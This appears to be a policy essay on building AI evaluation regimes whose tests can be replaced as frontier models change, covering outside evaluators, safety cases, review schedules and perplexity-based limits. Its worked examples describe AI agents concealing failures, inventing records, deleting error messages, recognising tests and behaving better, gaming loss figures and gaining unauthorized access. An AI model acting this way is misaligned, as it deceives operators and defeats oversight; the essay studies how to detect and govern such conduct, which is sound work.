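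In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using several groups reduces dependence on METR. It might also let readers compare evaluators if two of them examine the same question.

### Why these tests are harder to keep current

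Frontier AI developers build new models within months of the previous ones. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by August it had Mythos 5 and two successors that it hadn't released. A bank can check its loan-default model against a year of repayments, but a year-long test of a frontier model would finish after the model had become obsolete. An evaluator who needs six months to build a good test has to design it for a model that doesn't exist yet.

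Evaluators also have little record to check their predictions against. Unlike banks, which see thousands of defaults, they have never seen an AI catastrophe, so nobody knows whether a "low" rating corresponds to one chance in a hundred or one in a million. The incidents of 2026 are some of the best evidence so far, and SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of them. The alignment tests hadn't led to this change by themselves, which is a reason to doubt that they would give much warning of something worse.

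A model can also behave differently because it is being tested, unlike a tumour on a scan or an encryption algorithm in a laboratory. Companies sometimes do this under inspection too, but inspectors can make surprise visits. Surprising a model is harder because it may recognise a test from a few odd details in the text.

Developers have unusual control over the rules used to evaluate their own models. In the six months before its August report, Anthropic changed its thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. A standard is harder to trust when the company it applies to can change it while developing its next product.

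This freedom has arguably let the field adapt faster than any legal regime. Within two months of reporting its accident, AISI changed how it runs dangerous tests. METR moved quickly from reading a single report to working inside the company. By contrast, New York's audit rules haven't changed since 2023, and the FDA spent five years on its pilot before concluding that it needed a new law. If Congress had written the capability tests of 2024 into a statute, companies might still be running them, even though every frontier model would score near the maximum.

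This is a strong argument against fixing particular tests in law, but a weaker one against legal duties to test, give evaluators access or publish results, because those duties don't go out of date when a benchmark does. Companies can also loosen voluntary rules as quickly as they tighten them, as Anthropic did when it dropped the RSP's commitment to stop. In Anthropic's favour, it announced within months of revising its threshold for automated research that it had met the new one, which a company that only wanted an easier rule would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic itself decided whether it had met the threshold, and it also decides what to do next.

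## Designs for an evaluation regime that outlasts its tests

Frontier models change too quickly for anyone to write an alignment test that will last. A more realistic aim is a regime that can replace its tests while keeping the same goal. Other fields have tried most of the designs that people now propose, with mixed results.

### Lasting requirements and replaceable tests

The most basic design puts the goal in a durable rule and the measurements in a separate document that officials can revise, as NIAP does with its Protection Profiles. The rule shouldn't depend on any one kind of technology, a principle lawyers call technology neutrality. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examines it as one of several popular "policy one-liners", and Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, points out that its supporters use the term in different senses. Here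 it means wording the rule generally enough to cover products that don't exist yet.

Courts can sometimes extend old wording by looking at its purpose. The legal scholar Leenes describes how the Dutch Supreme Court decided that a provision on property covered electricity. The court reasoned that the provision protected people's assets, and that electricity, like other assets, has value and can be controlled, transferred and accumulated. The extension worked because electricity had the properties that mattered for the rule. A false rejection rate can't be extended in the same way to a chatbot that never approves or rejects anyone, because the rate measures errors in those decisions.

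Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), sorts the legal problems that follow technical change into four kinds. A new technology may need its own rules, it may be unclear how existing rules apply, those rules may cover too much or too little, or they may become obsolete. General wording mainly helps when rules are too narrow or obsolete, and it can easily make it less clear how they apply. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, goes further and argues from American copyright law that technology-neutral drafting is often self-defeating.

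Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by adding examples. According to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), companies, especially small ones, can find performance standards harder to apply than a requirement to install a certain component. Some technology-neutral regulations therefore list technologies that comply. An AI regulator could similarly name two or three tests that it currently accepts and say when it will reconsider them. The date matters because companies will tend to treat the examples as the whole rule.

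General wording can also contain unnoticed assumptions, as "intended purpose" did in the EU's AI Act. Drafters can look for them by applying a requirement to several technologies, including a hypothetical one.

### One requirement applied to four technologies

Suppose a regime requires that "the system does not conceal failures from its operator". The operator is whoever is responsible for running the system, and a failure is a result that the operator would want to correct. If concealment means that the system gives the operator no sign of the failure, testers don't have to decide whether the system intended to hide anything. They need two rates:

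- Concealment rate = failures the system didn't report ÷ all failures.
- False alarm rate = successes the system reported as failures ÷ all successes.

Testers need to measure how often a system raises false alarms as well as how often it conceals failures, because a system that always reports a failure conceals nothing but is useless. To calculate either rate, they need a record of failures that doesn't come from the system itself.

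To test the hypothetical lender's classifier, a tester could take 1,000 old forms and delete the income from 200 of them. The classifier should not score those 200. If it fills in an average income and returns an ordinary score for 30 of them, software can count those cases and calculate a concealment rate of 15%.

The lender's chatbot looks up fees in a document, so the tester removes the document in 200 of 1,000 conversations. Someone has to read the replies and decide whether "fees are usually around £20" counts as disclosing that the document is missing. The chatbot also raises a problem that the classifier didn't, because it talks to the customer but its operator is the lender. An honest reply to the customer doesn't alert the lender to the missing document unless the chatbot also records an error. A chatbot that ended every reply with "please check this with us" would have a false alarm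 rate of 100%, even though it might seem to conceal nothing.

Next, the lender has an agent move customer records to a new database and report on the result. The tester plants an obstacle, such as an unreadable file, in each of 200 of these jobs. The agent can hide a failure in more ways than the chatbot can. It might skip the file, invent plausible records or delete the error message. The tester therefore compares the agent's report with the finished database and with a log that the agent can't edit. The agent may recognise a planted obstacle as a test and behave better than usual.

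The last system, an imaginary one, runs a warehouse, learns continuously, produces no written reasoning and reports to its operator through a few gauges. Nobody can copy the state of its hardware. If pallets go missing while the gauges look normal, the system has concealed a failure, so the requirement still makes sense. A tester can misplace some pallets on purpose and watch the gauges. But the system is slightly different after each trial, and the tester can't reset it. A good result in January may mean little by June, so testers would need random checks throughout the year.

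| Technology | Independent record of failures | What testers must rebuild | Sign that the old test has stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Damaged forms, later repayments | The set of damaged forms | Forms scored without a warning turn out wrong more often in use than in the test |
| Chatbot | Removed documents, samples of real conversations | The way of judging replies | Careful readers disagree about what counts as admitting a failure |
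| Agent | The finished work and a protected log | Realistic jobs with planted obstacles | The agent conceals real failures more often than planted ones |
| Unfamiliar system | A separate count of the stock | The sampling plan and the method of reading reports | Testers can't detect a system that someone built to conceal failures |

The requirement, the two rates and the need for an independent record apply to all four technologies, but the methods for causing failures and reading reports do not.

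The signs in the last column are useful only if someone checks for them. For the agent, the planted obstacles might produce 2 unreported failures out of 200, or 1%, while an investigation of 500 failures from real use might find that the agent didn't report 40, or 8%. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the regime should stop relying on the planted test.

Testers can also check the test directly. They build or train, for example, 20 systems that they know conceal failures, mix them with ordinary ones and ask a separate team to find the ones that conceal failures. If the team found 18 of 20 among last year's agents but only 9 of 20 among this year's, the test has become much weaker, even if every commercial agent still passes it. This check is the most useful of the four because it doesn't require waiting for an accident. Its limitation is that a system that learned during training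 to conceal failures may do it differently from one that researchers built to conceal them.

### Expiry dates and planned adaptation

Somebody also has to schedule these checks. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) studied how American agencies update their rules. It defines planned adaptation as committing in advance to re-evaluate a policy from scratch and systematically gathering new evidence to do so. An expiry date, like the ones NIST sets for cryptographic algorithms, provides the commitment but not necessarily the evidence.

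The researchers collected 32 American initiatives to revise rules and found only five that met their definition. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any of those reviews had happened. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led it to adjust a rule.

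The best example is air pollution regulation, where the law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and an outside committee checks the summary. Separate policy officials then consider whether to change the standard. For airborne particles, Congress also funded extra research to inform upcoming reviews.

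These reviews changed the measurement as well as the limit. The EPA originally measured all suspended particles, which suited a concern with visible black smoke. Studies then linked the health effects mostly to small particles, so the agency switched to measuring particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. The requirement to protect health stayed the same. An alignment regime would need to do something very similar when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing.

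Even so, the EPA missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after lawsuits. McCray and colleagues give understandable reasons for agencies' reluctance. Companies may resist a rule that could soon change, officials don't want to look indecisive, and reviewing old rules uses up a small budget. In the prominent American cases, the pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agency. AI regulators would probably need legislators to impose it on them too. Companies also need time to adjust. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* summarises a 2016 conference where one of the two main questions was how companies cope with flexible rules.

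Five years is clearly too long for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting the timing of each review by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor for changes in a model's behaviour or configuration.

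A regulator that misses a review usually suffers no consequences. Legislators could change this by making permission to use a system expire with the test that supported it. The developer would then have a strong reason to demand the review and help pay for the evidence. It would also press for a quick renewal, so reviewers would need the right to refuse one.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

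A safety case doesn't depend on a fixed list of tests. It has three parts, which the hypothetical lender's agent can illustrate if the lender also lets it make payments:

- The claim says what is safe and for which use. For example, the agent won't conceal a failed payment from the lender's staff when it handles payments under £10,000.
- The argument explains why the claim follows from simpler ones. The payment network keeps its own record of every attempt, separate software compares this record with the agent's report every hour, and the agent can't alter either the record or the software.
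- The evidence supports each of the simpler claims. It might include the network's design, the results of 200 planted payment failures and a report from specialists who tried to alter the record.

If the lender replaces the agent's underlying model, the network still keeps its record, so that evidence remains valid. But the new model may be better at breaking into software, so the specialists have to repeat their work. Unlike a single test score, a well-written safety case shows which evidence depends on the old technology.

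Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, also failed to do its job properly.

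Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as a document to finish rather than as a chance to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous. An AI company that has already chosen a release date could easily do the same.

The usual remedy is to have someone look for flaws in the safety case. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set shared norms for testing each other's safety cases this way before they first use a new model. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify most or all aspects of a company's safety case at the second of their four levels of assurance. They roughly estimate that this audit would take months and cost $1 million or more. An audit at the lowest level might cost $300,000 to $600,000, but the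 auditors would accept most of the company's statements without checking them.

Companies should also state beforehand what would defeat the claim. The lender could write that one concealed payment failure in real use, or one successful attempt to alter the record, ends the agent's permission to make payments. Such a specific commitment is harder to explain away than a general promise to reconsider the evidence.

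### Independent experts and monitoring after release

Singapore accredits testers, and Anthropic places evaluators from METR inside the company. The main attraction of both approaches is that a skilled tester can design a new test when a new kind of system appears. But testers' skills can also go out of date, and an evaluator working inside a company may become dependent on it.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to deal with this, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. It would be a non-profit whose standards need final government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would assume the worst about what it was withholding, as financial auditors may do. This rule would help most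 with resident evaluators, because a company can otherwise limit what they see without consequence.

The FDA is considering whether to accept less evidence about generative devices before sale if they are monitored more closely afterwards. It has long done the same for medicines. McCray and colleagues describe the older system for reporting side effects as weak. It relied on busy doctors to suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment and file a report. Monitoring of AI agents can be much better, since software can record everything they do. But an operator won't report failures that the agent conceals, so the monitoring has to use records that the agent doesn't control.

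Accident investigation is a better model for the most serious failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps teams ready to examine every American civil aviation accident. The board was once part of the Department of Transportation, whose aviation agency certifies aircraft. In 1974 cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight, and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation agency and the White House of having resisted the board's recommendations. Congress then made the board independent. The NTSB can't change rules, but it has made well over 10,000 recommendations, and authorities have adopted more than 80% of them.

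An AI equivalent could also investigate near misses, such as an agent gaining unauthorized access but doing no damage. But like monitoring, it couldn't replace testing where the first failure could be catastrophic.

### When no valid test exists

There may be months or years between the failure of an old test and the arrival of a new one. A regime should state in advance what happens in the meantime. If it doesn't, testers will probably keep using the old test. Regulators have three main options:

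- They can exclude the technology from the rules, as American bank regulators did with generative AI in SR 26-2.
- They can restrict it to uses where people have another way to catch failures. The imaginary warehouse system could run one site, with staff counting the stock every evening.
- They can hold it back until a valid test exists.

Exclusion avoids false confidence but gives the developer no reason to pay for a better test, while a hold gives it a very strong one. For most systems, restriction seems the best default because it allows some use and produces evidence for the next test. A hold makes more sense when failures would be severe and irreversible, or when nobody can detect them independently.

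A hold can create an "overhang", a risk that Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise about limits on new models in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Developers would keep discovering better training methods during the hold and might use them all at once when it ended. Someone could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

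A hold also needs a condition for ending it. In a comment on the LessWrong post Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it's safe to resume. He might be right if the condition is to show that a model is safe in general. A narrower condition is more practical, such as requiring an independent team to find at least 18 of 20 systems that researchers built to conceal failures. Meeting it wouldn't prove that a new model is safe, but it would show that testers could again detect one known danger.

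### Perplexity as a measure that might last

Any trigger for a hold has to keep working as models change. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the tester looks at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

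loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since it can store likely text in fewer bits, and Pachocki argues that most of modern AI's abilities come from this process.

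*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that perplexity has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A model can't reach a maximum score on perplexity as it can on an exam, although there is an unknown limit to how well anything can predict text.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

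At Anthropic, Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss measures only pretraining and ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article, show how much this leaves out:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Combined capability score |
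|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already raised a similar concern about laws that assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs.

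Kaplan also warns that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, and with almost no effort. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training data and code, and perhaps retrain the model to recover abilities the company had hidden.

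A limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to cause misalignment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents.

Honest companies could also get numbers that can't be compared, because they divide text into tokens differently. The three tokens in the earlier example have a combined probability of 1/64. If another company's model gives the same passage the same probability but divides it into six tokens, its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, although it predicts the passage equally well. Davidmanheim raises this problem because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Calculating the loss per character on a shared set of texts would mostly solve it.

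We can estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit by comparing models with the same perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov did this for reasoning models with public weights and found that capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also applies to the leading companies, a limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and companies would put more effort into other methods if pretraining were closed to them.

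Perplexity also can't outlast every change in technology. Larsen and colleagues ask what would happen if a company trained a model to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The imaginary warehouse system doesn't predict text, so it has no perplexity. Even for models that do predict text, low perplexity doesn't show whether a model conceals failures.

A perplexity threshold would be more useful as an alarm than as a limit on its own. Pachocki expects that when the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, they will gain further transformative capabilities and recognise tests more often, and alignment audits will become weaker. A regime could require developers to recheck all their alignment tests before using any model in that range. Because perplexity doesn't capture reinforcement learning, other measurements should also trigger the recheck. Kaplan suggests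 measuring a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well people oversee agents and how companies divide their computing power.

### Who should retire a test

Letting any one party decide alone whether and how to replace a test would be a mistake. Developers are often the first to learn that a test no longer works, but they may benefit from an easier replacement. Commercial testers have an interest in keeping the tests they sell. Regulators have the authority to decide, but they may lack the expertise and can take years.

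McCray and colleagues found that the five successful programmes they studied all separated "learning" from "changing", with one body assessing the evidence and another deciding what to do about the rule. For AI, an independent technical body could run the checks with known concealers, investigate incidents and publish a finding when a test stops working. The regulator would then choose the replacement. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors define their own metrics, not just validate those a company has selected.

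Once the technical body announces that a test misses most concealment, a developer should immediately lose the right to cite a pass as evidence of safety. A failure may still be informative, because a test can miss many dangerous systems and still correctly flag others. The developer's underlying duty should continue, and the regime's rule for missing tests should determine whether the developer can keep using the system.

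This arrangement reduces the risk that a company will call a test obsolete just because it expects to fail. The company could still propose a replacement, but it should have to run both tests on the same systems. Suppose the old test catches 12 of 20 systems known to conceal something, and the new one catches 15. The new test catches more overall but might still miss 4 of the 12 that the old one caught. If so, the regulator could keep both tests until someone explained why the new one missed those 4.

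Thresholds need similar protection, since companies such as Anthropic can revise their own. The law could require a company that changes a threshold to report its results against both the old and new versions for a year, and to name any model that passes only under the new one. The company could still correct a bad threshold quickly, and outsiders would see which models passed because of the change.
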